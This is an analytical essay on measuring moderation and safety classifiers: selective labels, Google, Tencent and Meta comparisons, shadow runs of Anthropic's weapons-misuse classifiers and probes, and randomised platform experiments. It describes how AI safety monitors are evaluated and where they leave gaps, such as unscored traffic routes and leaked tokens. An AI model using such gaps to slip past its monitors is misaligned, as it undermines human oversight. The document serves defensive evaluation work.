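Labelling costs money, but the existing system has already produced a large archive of labels that can be used at no extra cost. Reviewers have checked only the posts it flagged, so treating the rest as clean may miss violations.

In the example, this counts the 490 violations that only the candidate found as errors. Only the 1,350 violations that both systems flagged count as correct, so the candidate's precision appears to be 1,350 ÷ 2,200 = 61.4%, when it is really 83.6%. The incumbent's precision stays at 82.5%, and its recall appears to be 100% because the method assumes that it flagged every violation. No candidate could beat that recall, and the more violations a candidate found that the incumbent had missed, the lower the candidate's precision would appear.

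In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective-labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a company that wanted to test a model against its loan officers, using records of past loans. The repayment record showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but there was no such record when the model would have approved a loan that an officer refused. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds the same problem in fields including medical testing, child welfare and social media moderation.

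D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that calculates the best and worst cases for the missing outcomes instead of guessing them. In the example, the uncertain posts are the 700 that only the candidate flagged. The candidate's precision is 61.4% if none of them violates policy and 93.2% (2,050 ÷ 2,200) if all of them do. The figure from the archive is therefore the worst case, not a measurement of the candidate's precision. The incumbent's 82.5% lies between the two limits, so the archived data aren't enough to tell which system is more precise.

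A moderation team can still review a post that the existing system allowed, provided the service kept the post and enough of the conversation around it. This is an advantage over lenders, who can't find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

#### Getting the missing labels

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items is the most general remedy because it can reveal violations that every system missed, but it is slow. A random sample of 5,000 posts from the million would contain only three or four of the 700 that the candidate alone flagged, far too few to measure its precision on them.

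Sampling the disagreements takes much less labeling. Labeling 200 of those 700 posts would show that about 70% violate policy, give or take six points, which is enough to show that the 61.4% figure is badly wrong. But this sample excludes violations that both systems missed, so a team also needs to review random posts to measure true recall.

If reviewers already check some unflagged posts, the team can reweight the archive by the inverse of each labelled post's chance of review, so a post with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. Suppose reviewers check one in ten posts with a middling score from the incumbent and one in a thousand with a low score. Of the 700 posts that only the candidate flagged, 600 have middling scores. Reviewers have labelled 60 of those and found 42 violations, which count as 420. The other 100 have low scores, and 70 of them violate policy, but reviewers have probably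 seen none of the 100. The reweighted estimate of the candidate's precision is then 80.5%, much closer to the truth than 61.4%. If reviewers had labelled one of the 70, it would count as 1,000 violations, although the low-scoring group contains only 100 posts.

Reweighting fails for posts that had no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that cases that people dismiss very easily may never appear in the labelled data, and a model trained on that data can only extrapolate to them. One example would be a threat in slang that both the reviewers and the existing system take for a joke. Reweighting also requires knowing each post's chance of review. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that if the choice of what to label depended on something nobody recorded, adjusting for the recorded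 features doesn't remove the bias. In moderation, the unrecorded factor could be a reviewer's hunch about an account or a phone complaint.

### Google's advertising studies

Two older studies from Google's advertising business report real comparisons like this. Image models have improved greatly since, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the overlap between the old and new systems is still instructive.

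Google has to check ads before showing them, and running a large language model on every image was too expensive. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra et al., 2024) describes how Google reduced the number of images the model reviewed for its policy on sexual content. The system selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or received high scores from older models. It removed duplicates, grouped similar images into clusters and sent representatives of the clusters to a language model that also accepts images. It then copied the model's verdicts to near-duplicates. Of 400 million images collected over 30 days, the language model reviewed only about 400,000.

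The pipeline flagged roughly twice as many images as an existing model that did not use a language model, and its precision was higher. It therefore found at least roughly twice as many violations, which supports the paper's claim of twice the recall. As with relative recall, the ratio between the two systems' recall does not depend on how many violations both missed.

The pipeline's recall could still be low, because the selection began with what Google already knew. A new kind of violating image from an account with a clean record might never have reached the language model. Qiao and colleagues also don't report how many of the images caught by the existing model the pipeline missed, so the doubling doesn't show that Google could have switched off the older model. They say that the pipeline helped remove more than 15% of policy-violating impressions (times an ad was shown). That is much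 less than a doubling would suggest, perhaps because Google's other checks already caught many of the same ads or because the newly found images had few views.

*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) includes enough data to calculate the new system's overlap with the existing one. The new system needs almost no labelled training images. Policy experts use a language model to help them write descriptions of forbidden and permitted content. Another model converts the descriptions and images into lists of numbers, so that an image's numbers are close to those of text that describes it. If an ad image matches clearly more forbidden descriptions than permitted ones, the system flags it. A fine-tuned language model reviews the unclear cases, and people review the cases it can't resolve.

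On images of tobacco, they compared this system with an existing classifier:

| | Precision | Relative recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| New system | 90.8% | 63.4% |
| Existing classifier | 89.1% | 48.2% |

The new system scores higher on both measures, but replacing the old classifier with it would have lost more than a third of the pooled violations, or about three-quarters of what the old classifier caught. The relative recalls add up to 111.6% because violations found by both systems are counted twice. Only 11.6% of the pooled violations were therefore found by both, while the new system alone found 51.8% and the old classifier alone found 36.6%.

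Running both systems would have lowered precision only slightly. For every 1,000 pooled violations, the new system made about 64 wrong flags and the old one about 59. Even if none of these overlapped, the combined precision would be 89%. Luo and colleagues also report "incremental coverage": the violations that only the new system found equaled 107.3% of the old classifier's total. This summarizes the new system's value better than its lead in relative recall, because it counts only violations the old classifier missed.

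Such a small overlap also suggests that both systems missed many violations. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate animal populations: they catch animals on two occasions and count how many turn up both times. If each system found violations independently of the other, the pool of 1,000 would come from a total of about 2,600, and true recall would be about 24% for the new system and 18% for the old. But independence is doubtful. If the systems specialise in different kinds of tobacco image, the overlap would be small even with few misses, and the estimated total would be too high. Checking a random sample of unflagged images is the only way to distinguish between the two explanations.

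The lead in precision is less certain than the overlap. Luo and colleagues say that human reviewers labeled the images, but not how many they labeled. If they had reviewed 1,000 flags per system, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.7-point lead.

### Tencent's replay

A new system can also be worth adopting because it saves reviewers time. Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, checks more than 200,000 texts a day against its rules. In *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning*, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapted Tencent's language model to a series of review tasks. They gave each task a small set of extra weights and added a shared set for what the tasks have in common, so that learning a new task would do less harm to performance on earlier ones.

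They then compared the adapted model with the production system. The body of the paper calls this an offline A/B test, although the abstract describes it as real-world testing. They measured the "stripping rate", the share of items that a system approves or blocks with enough confidence to skip human review.

| Share of items | Video: production | Video: new model | Social: production | Social: new model |
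|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved automatically | 5.3% | 15.5% | 22.2% | 20.6% |
| Blocked automatically | 8.2% | 13.0% | 12.0% | 16.8% |
| Left for people | 86.5% | 71.2% | 65.8% | 62.6% |

On the video platform, the share of items decided without human review rose by 15.3 percentage points, from 13.5% to 28.8%. The paper presents this as a 15.3% cut in the cost of manual review. But reviewers would see 71,200 of every 100,000 items instead of 86,500, so their workload would fall by about 18%. On the social platform, it would fall by about 5%.

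Kang and colleagues give no error rate for these automatic decisions, so the stripping rate alone can't show that the new model is better. A team can make any model decide every item automatically by setting the confidence threshold low enough, and an overconfident model can have a higher stripping rate at the same threshold. The new model averaged 63% accuracy on a benchmark drawn from three Tencent services, against 53% to 61% for the alternatives. That figure includes the difficult items that would go to people, so it doesn't measure the error rate of the automatic decisions.

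The type of decision also matters. On the social platform, automatic approvals fell slightly and automatic blocks rose by 40%, so the whole gain came from blocking more posts without human review. Mistakes in these blocks hurt users most directly.

Tencent could have checked this with little extra work. People reviewed most of the video items under the production system, so many of the items that the new model would decide alone should already have had a human verdict. Comparing the model's confident decisions with those verdicts would have given an error rate. A team could then set both systems' thresholds to allow the same error rate and compare how much human review each one saves.

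### Meta's comparisons with people and older systems

Meta has made the broadest public claims that new AI outperforms an existing moderation system. The claims are about large language models, which Meta is introducing alongside its older classifiers and using to replace much of its human review.

| Published | What Meta tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Selected policies | Older models and people | Better than older models in early tests; beyond human performance in some areas |
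| December 2025 | Celebrity impersonation | Current automation and human review | Better than both |
| March 2026 | Adult sexual solicitation | Review teams | Over twice the violations, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| March 2026 | Scams that steal login details | Review teams | 5,000 attempts a day that no team had caught |
| June 2026 | Average across tests | People | 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations |

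Meta's claims became more specific over time. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said, without giving figures, that it was already using language models to clear posts from review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a single test on impersonation, also without figures. Meta (2026) gave the first figures when it announced its plan to deploy the new systems across its apps over several years. The Financial Times made the later averages public, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). They come from tests since March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta repeated them in a November statement to the Guardian, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to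 Be Severely Broken* (2026).

None of these claims came with a sample size, a margin of error or a definition of a mistake.

#### What could count as a mistake

The result on adult solicitation depends heavily on how "mistake rate" is defined. Suppose human reviewers removed 1,000 violating posts and 100 innocent ones, so about 9% of their removals were wrong. The AI removes 2,000 violating posts, and its mistake rate is 60% lower. If the mistake rate is the share of removals that are wrong, it falls to 3.6%, or about 75 wrongful removals. If it is the share of innocent posts in the same pool that are removed, the AI makes 40 wrongful removals. The reported 60% reduction could therefore mean either 25% or 60% fewer wrongful removals. Either would be a good result, as long as the reviewers and the AI judged the same posts.

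Meta doesn't say whether they did. If the AI scanned all traffic and human reviewers saw only the posts in their queue, the AI could find twice as many violations without judging any single post better. Users would still benefit, because Meta would remove more violating posts. But the result would measure the AI's capacity, and a fair alternative would have been to send reviewers a better selection of posts.

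The scam figure, five thousand a day, belongs in one cell of an agreement table, the violations that only the AI found. Finding scams that every existing team missed is a real contribution. To decide whether the AI could replace those teams, Meta would also need to know how many scams the teams caught that the AI missed, and how many honest messages the AI stopped.

Two of Meta's other results compare periods instead of systems. With the new AI, user reports of impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, and with another system, views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. These results are closer to measuring harm than a count of flags is, but they could have other explanations. For example, scammers may have switched to impersonating less famous people, whom the first figure doesn't cover.

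#### Averages and the rule for switching

Meta requires new technology to first beat its existing systems in all tests. Every model must also meet accuracy benchmarks, which Meta doesn't publish. The company compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers as well.

The rule is much stricter if each combination of policy and language counts as a separate test than if a single test covers them all. With 50 independent tests, a candidate with a 95% chance of winning each would win all of them only about 8% of the time.

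The later figures are averages, and an average can improve while some users get worse decisions. Suppose people make 100 mistakes in each of two languages, and the AI makes 60 in one and 114 in the other. The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 14% more in the second language. This is a realistic worry. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the new systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Their complaints and Meta's averages could both be true.

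The averages are also much smaller than the result for adult solicitation, with 10% more violations found rather than over 100% more. Companies announce their best results first, so a large gain on one policy doesn't reliably predict gains on the others. The smaller gain is more believable for the whole system, and it would still matter on a service of Meta's size. But small gains need more careful measurement, because a modest flaw in the labels could produce or erase them.

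By June 2026, according to the Financial Times report, language models had taken over half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Employees said Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denied. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work but had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A paired comparison applies only to the two systems compared, so evidence that Gemini outperformed human reviewers would not show that Muse Spark does too. Meta published its averages without naming the model that achieved them.

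#### Which people, and who decides what is correct

Whether a model is better than human reviewers depends on which reviewers it is compared with. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a technical paper on models trained for Meta's products, reports a training method that can produce models better than the average human reviewer and close to the accuracy of experts on three classification tasks drawn from production data. This claim is more precise than those in the company's announcements. Such a model could greatly help a service whose ordinary reviewers work quickly through long queues, but a service that sends its hardest cases to experts might lose accuracy by replacing them.

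The comparison also depends on who decides which verdicts are correct. If expert reviewers supply the reference labels, every disagreement with them counts as an error, so a model can score higher than ordinary reviewers but not higher than the experts. If the labels are the review team's original decisions, the team scores 100% by definition. Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which suggests expert labels, but it doesn't describe how it scores the comparison or whether the experts can see the AI's verdict.

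The training data can cause a related problem. According to heise online, Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. These decisions are careful labels, but a post usually enters the appeals archive only if Meta acted on it and its author objected. The archive therefore lacks harmful posts that Meta never noticed and wrongful removals that users did not appeal. A test set from the same archive would favour a model that had learned patterns specific to that archive.

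*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), an independent comparison from the same period, tested professional reviewers against models that handle several media, such as images and text. The task was brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content. The reviewers had a higher F1 score than every model in all three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The models' weakness was precision, not recall. Gemini models matched or exceeded the reviewers' recall on drugs and on children's content, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 95% on death and conflict, against 96% for people. These were general-purpose models, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the result is weak evidence about Meta's current systems. It does show that a model can find as many violations as people and still make worse decisions overall.

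Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Part of this fall could come from a change in measurement, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced in March that AI would also help to measure prevalence from the next reports onwards. Meta had already attributed an earlier apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better training for the people who label the samples. Relabelling one old sample with the new method would show how much of the fall is real. If similar language models both enforce the rules and label the sample, they may also miss the same violations, which would then be counted as clean posts.

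The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, welcomed the potential of the new systems but urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). The Board's co-chairs also offered to assess the systems independently. Meta could meet much of the Board's request without revealing any posts by publishing an agreement table for each policy and language, with the number of items labelled in each cell and who labelled them. Outsiders could then calculate precision and relative recall for both systems and see which violations Meta would stop catching if it switched.

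## Running a new classifier silently on live traffic

Shadow deployment tests a new classifier on live traffic while the existing one still makes every decision. Unlike a comparison on stored traffic, it is not limited to the days a team stored. It is usually the first step in putting a new model into service, according to *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), because engineers can watch the model under real conditions without affecting the live system.

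### The steps of a shadow run

For a classifier that screens requests to an AI assistant, a shadow run works like this:

1. The service copies each request, or a random share of requests, to the candidate.
2. The incumbent scores the original, and its verdict alone decides whether the user gets an answer.
3. The candidate scores the copy.
4. The service records both verdicts, both scores and the time each system took.
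5. The team compares the two systems' flag rates, disagreements, delays and costs.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool that automates most of this. It copies requests to the new model in real time, returns only the production model's responses, and lets the customer log or discard the new model's.

The flag rate shows how many refusals or human reviews the candidate would cause. Reviewers can label a sample of the disagreements between the candidate and the existing system, as they would with stored traffic. Nobody waits for the candidate's verdict during the run, so the team needs to take more care in measuring delay. If the candidate sends 5% of requests to a slow second model, the median delay won't reflect that model, so the team should also look at the slowest few per cent of requests.

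A shadow run is good at finding recurring false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output, partly by detecting repeated text. On its first day in shadow mode, it raised an alarm over a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared, and the alarm would have recurred daily. The offline test contained only four innocent cases, so it isn't surprising that it missed the fault. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days.

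Those 26 days without an alarm are limited evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms. If days are independent, a monitor with a 10% chance of a false alarm each day would still raise none in 26 days about 6% of the time. The lack of alarms also doesn't show whether the monitor missed anything.

### What copying traffic costs

During a shadow run, the team pays for two classifiers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, warn that monitoring every interaction with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service. A team can save money by sending only a sample of requests to the new classifier, but when flags are rare, a small sample contains too few to estimate the flag rate well. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 10,000 requests yield about five flags, while a million yield about 500, enough to estimate the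 rate to within about 9% of its true value.

Copying also creates a privacy problem, because a second system processes people's messages and its logs may collect the most sensitive ones in one place. If the team keeps only the scores, nobody can check whether a flag was right. A reasonable compromise is to keep text only for the items that reviewers will label, restrict who can read it and delete it soon after labelling. Google removed personal information from the user traffic that Kramár and colleagues used to train and test their classifiers.

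### Two-stage screening

A two-stage system reduces the computing bill by running a cheap model on every item and an expensive model only on the suspicious ones, as DoorDash does with chat messages. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for TikTok videos. The cheap stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and filters out 97.5% of the traffic. A language model that also accepts images then judges the rest. The whole system costs 1.5% as much as running the language model on everything.

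The drawback is that violations dropped by the cheap model never reach the expensive one. If the cheap model forwards 90% of violations and the expensive model catches 80% of those, overall recall is 72%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can miss violations in this way. They drew their 50,000 offline test videos from the cheap model's output, so the test could not measure those misses.

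A second stage can also serve only to correct false positives. In *SIRF* (2026), a language model re-examines cases that an older model has flagged on an online platform. It releases about 20% of the older model's false positives, but it can't catch anything the older model missed.

For AI assistants, the low-compute stage can be a probe, a very small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations, the numbers it already computes while processing text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

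Google's version has two thresholds. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends inputs with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Anthropic's silent run on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cunningham and colleagues ran their system silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

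The new system starts with a probe that scores every exchange, meaning the user's message and the assistant's reply, while the assistant is still writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. For example, if a chemistry student's question scores +2 on the probe and −3 on the second classifier, the final score is −0.25. If the final threshold is 0, the score is below it and the student gets an answer.

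During the month, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The full system flagged 0.05%, or about five queries in 10,000, which would have led to refusals. If Anthropic had refused everything the probe escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many queries, so a probe this sensitive needs the second classifier to be usable.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes Constitutional Classifiers that were already blocking requests to Sonnet 4.5. If these existing classifiers cut off a reply, the candidate classifier may have received only the part before the cut, which would make its flag rate slightly too low. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how they treated these exchanges or how many of the candidate's flags the existing classifiers also raised. A shadow run can record the overlap with almost no extra work.

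### Thresholds set on proxy data

A team has to choose a threshold before the run starts, often without any labelled live traffic. It therefore uses proxy data, a collection that it hopes is similar. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public set of a million conversations with ChatGPT. For their first two designs, they set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The paper then gives the rates on production traffic:

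| System | Setting on WildChat | Flagged in production | Relative computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier | Not stated | 0.050% | 3.5 |

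The WildChat proxy overestimated the flag rate in both of the top rows. It implied 1,000 flags per million queries for each system, but the last-generation system produced 730 and the exchange classifier 380. A single correction factor would not have corrected both estimates, because the two systems' production rates differed almost twofold. The two-stage system's 0.036% is a less direct test of the proxy, because its first stage can only reduce the number of exchanges that the second stage flags.

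Some of these differences may come from the traffic. In Anthropic's tests, the last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, and people may use the two models for different work. According to the paper's appendix, the production rates come from the first week after deployment, which fits poorly with a month-long silent run. The table is good evidence that proxy and production rates differ, but it isn't reliable for ranking systems with rates as close as 0.036% and 0.050%.

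A flag rate below the target means the threshold is higher than the team intended. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of queries, it could have lowered the exchange classifier's threshold and perhaps caught more real violations.

Proxies can also err in the other direction. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of around 900,000 tokens, made by padding real coding questions with code. One probe wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of the long ones. The probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones. Few real prompts are that long, but tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed the first probe's high error rate on long ones.

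Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. The weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so each missed attack still counts more than each wrong flag. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, one missed attack counts about as much as 100 wrong flags.

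### Where the 0.38% figure comes from

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared refusals by a model with and without classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the Free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A version covering four kinds of weapon had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, and an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic.

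The 0.05%, by contrast, is the total share of queries flagged by a system that covers all four kinds of weapon. A conversation can contain many queries, so a rate per conversation will usually be higher than a rate per query.

The 0.38% increase is also imprecise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, says it was not statistically significant. A paired test might have been more sensitive. Under McNemar's test, a net increase of 19 refusals would be significant if fewer than about 94 conversations had different outcomes with and without the classifiers.

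The last-generation system in the table is a fairer baseline, because Cunningham and colleagues report its rate in the same terms as the new one. The new system's rate is 0.05%, about 32% lower than the last-generation system's 0.073%. The new system also flagged about a third more traffic than the exchange classifier, but the extra flags may be worthwhile because the new system costs about a fortieth as much to run.

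The exchange classifier may already have been in production. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers, and by half since May. Those ratios match the falls from 0.38% to 0.038% and from 0.073% to 0.038%. If the match is not a coincidence, switching to the new system would have slightly increased refusals on Sonnet 4.5 while greatly reducing costs.

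### From a flag rate to error rates

A shadow run records a new classifier's verdicts but doesn't provide labels to check them against. The documentation for ezrules, a tool for testing and running decision rules, warns that its shadow results show how often a rule gives each outcome, but not whether those outcomes are correct. A classifier that flags 0.05% of requests could be catching nearly every dangerous request or flagging only harmless questions about chemistry homework.

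Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% refusal rate as the proportion of all queries refused. Because the system ran silently, these must be queries it would have refused, and some may have been real requests for help with weapons. Anthropic's post nevertheless calls the figure a refusal rate "on harmless queries", and United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* calls it a false positive rate.

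The misreading barely affects the estimated false positive rate. When violations are rare, that rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, so at most about 0.05% of innocent queries were flagged. This is a strong result even without labels. But the flag rate doesn't measure recall, and precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Labels would supply the missing measures. Suppose a service runs a system with Anthropic's escalation and flag rates on 10 million queries, and experts label a random sample from each of three groups. The labelling results here are invented:

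| Group | Queries | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Escalated, then cleared | 545,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Cleared by the probe | 9,450,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 to about 14,000 |

Precision is 30%. The other 3,500 flags are wrong, so the false positive rate is 0.035%. These two figures took only 500 labels.

Recall is much harder to estimate. If the probe cleared no violations, recall is about 58%. But even if experts find none in 2,000 queries, the 95% upper limit is about 14,000 violations among the 9.45 million, which would make recall only 9%. To lower that limit to 1,000, experts would have to label about 28,000 of these queries and find no violations. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* could estimate recall from a random sample because harmful posts on Bluesky are far more common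 than requests for help with weapons are likely to be. For very rare violations, teams rely mainly on offline tests with many known cases.

### What changes when the classifier starts to act

Even a fully labelled shadow run can't show how users would react to the candidate's decisions. A student whose question the candidate would have blocked still gets an answer, so nobody learns whether the student would have rephrased it, complained or left. Anthropic lets users continue an interrupted conversation with Sonnet 4, an older model that poses less risk, but a silent run can't measure how many would choose to do so.

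The flag rate per query could also rise or fall at launch, even if the same people ask about the same subjects. In a silent run, the student's conversation continues, and the candidate might flag five more messages about the same homework. With real refusals, the student might give up after one flag or try ten different wordings.

As with an offline test, recall may also fall after launch, once offenders start adapting to the candidate.

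The code that carries out actions also goes untested. *Shadow Mode and Canary Deployment for ML Models*, a guide for engineers, says that a shadow system must never write to production databases or trigger other effects. This protects users, but the team can't test whether a flag stops the right reply, bans the right account or sends the right notice. Sharma and colleagues found such a fault during their tests. Their classifier correctly flagged harmful replies, but an error in the deployment code let up to 128 more tokens through. In a log of verdicts, these replies would have appeared as successes.

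A classifier also can't log traffic that never reaches it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A silent run on users' traffic would not have exposed that gap, but the gap would have shown up in a comparison, for each route into the service, of how many requests the assistant answered and how many the classifier scored.

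After a silent run, a team can test the candidate classifier's actions through a canary deployment, in which the classifier controls a small share of traffic and the team increases that share if the results are good. Some problems appear only at full scale, and Anthropic had to retune its later safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after launch.

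## Randomised experiments on live platforms

A canary deployment becomes a randomised live experiment, or A/B test, when the platform randomly assigns users or posts to the candidate or the incumbent. This measures the effect of acting on a model's verdicts, which replays and silent runs cannot do. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the decisions. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because another event, such as a football tournament, might start in the same week as the new model.

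The team wants to know

effect = average outcome if the candidate decides everything − average outcome if the incumbent decides everything.

A randomised experiment that compares two groups on the same platform gives the right answer only if moderation decisions about one group don't affect the other. They can, because people in both groups read the same posts and reply to each other. Statisticians call this interference. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) cites evidence that the resulting bias can be about as large as the effect being measured.

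The form that interference takes depends on what the team assigns at random:

| Assigned at random | What the test measures well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | What people see, and how they react | Authors still reach the other group, so they have little reason to change |
| Authors | What people post after a removal | Other authors' posts fill the gap and gain views |
| Items | How many views and reports each post gets | One author can have posts in both groups |

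### Assigning viewers

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial covered 100,000 members, and Nextdoor hid offensive material from half of them. In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after somebody had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would probably remove it. Many members had already read the comment by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used Google's Perspective classifier to score posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared. It hid those with a toxicity score of at least 0.70, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

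Neither trial found a significant change in how often members visited or how much they read and posted. Grüning and Katsaros argue that the filter's weakness can't explain this, because the result was the same when the reduction rose from 12% to 95%. But the second filter was stronger only in percentage terms. The average test member saw about 0.28 fewer offensive comments than the average control member in the first trial, and about 0.25 fewer offensive posts and comments combined in the second. Control members in the second trial saw an offensive post only about once in 1,700 post views, so hiding nearly all of them could hardly change how often people visited.

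ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment run from outside the platforms that did find a change. A browser extension hid toxic content from volunteers, who then spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. The extension may have hidden far more than Nextdoor did, and people who agree to install one may not be typical users.

The Nextdoor trials were also unlikely to detect deterrence. A member's group determined only what that member saw, so someone who wrote an insult received no notice and still reached every reader in the control group. Offensive comments were also rare, and judging by the published averages and spreads, the first trial could have missed a fall of about a third in the number that members wrote.

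### Assigning authors

A team that wants to know whether removal changes what people post next should randomly assign authors to treatment and control groups. The Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used the classifier's thresholds to approximate this without random assignment. Grüning and Katsaros report that, in that study, deleting a comment made its author less likely to post similar ones, while hiding a comment had no significant effect. They suggest that the effects differed because Facebook told authors about deletions but not about hidden comments. The one-day posting ban for repeat offenders may also have contributed.

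Randomising by author makes the two groups compete for readers. Suppose the candidate system removes a tenth of the posts by authors in its group. Feeds fill the gaps partly with posts by the control group, whose authors gain readers and may post more. If they do, the test exaggerates how much the candidate would reduce posting, because no authors would gain readers this way if it moderated the whole platform.

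Platforms can avoid this by splitting authors and viewers into two halves and showing viewers only the authors in their own half. Viewers then have less to choose from and engage less for that reason alone. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) finds that this distortion is about ten times larger for the unfamiliar content that platforms show people to explore their tastes than for the whole feed, and that for such content it can be as large as a typical treatment effect.

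Users also influence one another directly. Fraiberger (2026) reports a 20-week trial on X in Nigeria with 73,136 users who had engaged with hate speech. Videos from Nigerian celebrities reduced hate content by 2.5% to 5.5%. When the videos reached more of a user's audience, untreated members of that audience also reposted less of that user's hate content. Comparing treated and untreated users would miss part of this benefit because both groups changed.

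*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes two parallel experiments in which the video platform Kuaishou tested a strategy for increasing sharing. One assigned individual users to treatment or control, and the other assigned whole clusters of connected users. In the first, sharing between treated and control users biases the estimate towards too small an effect. Assigning clusters reduces this bias by keeping more of the sharing within one group, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare, which usually widens the margin of error.

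### Assigning posts

A team can also assign each post to one system or the other, so that the same system moderates it for all viewers. Meta does something similar to measure the benefit of enforcement. According to its *Integrity holdouts*, the company leaves a small subset of violating content up for a limited time and compares it with content it acted on immediately.

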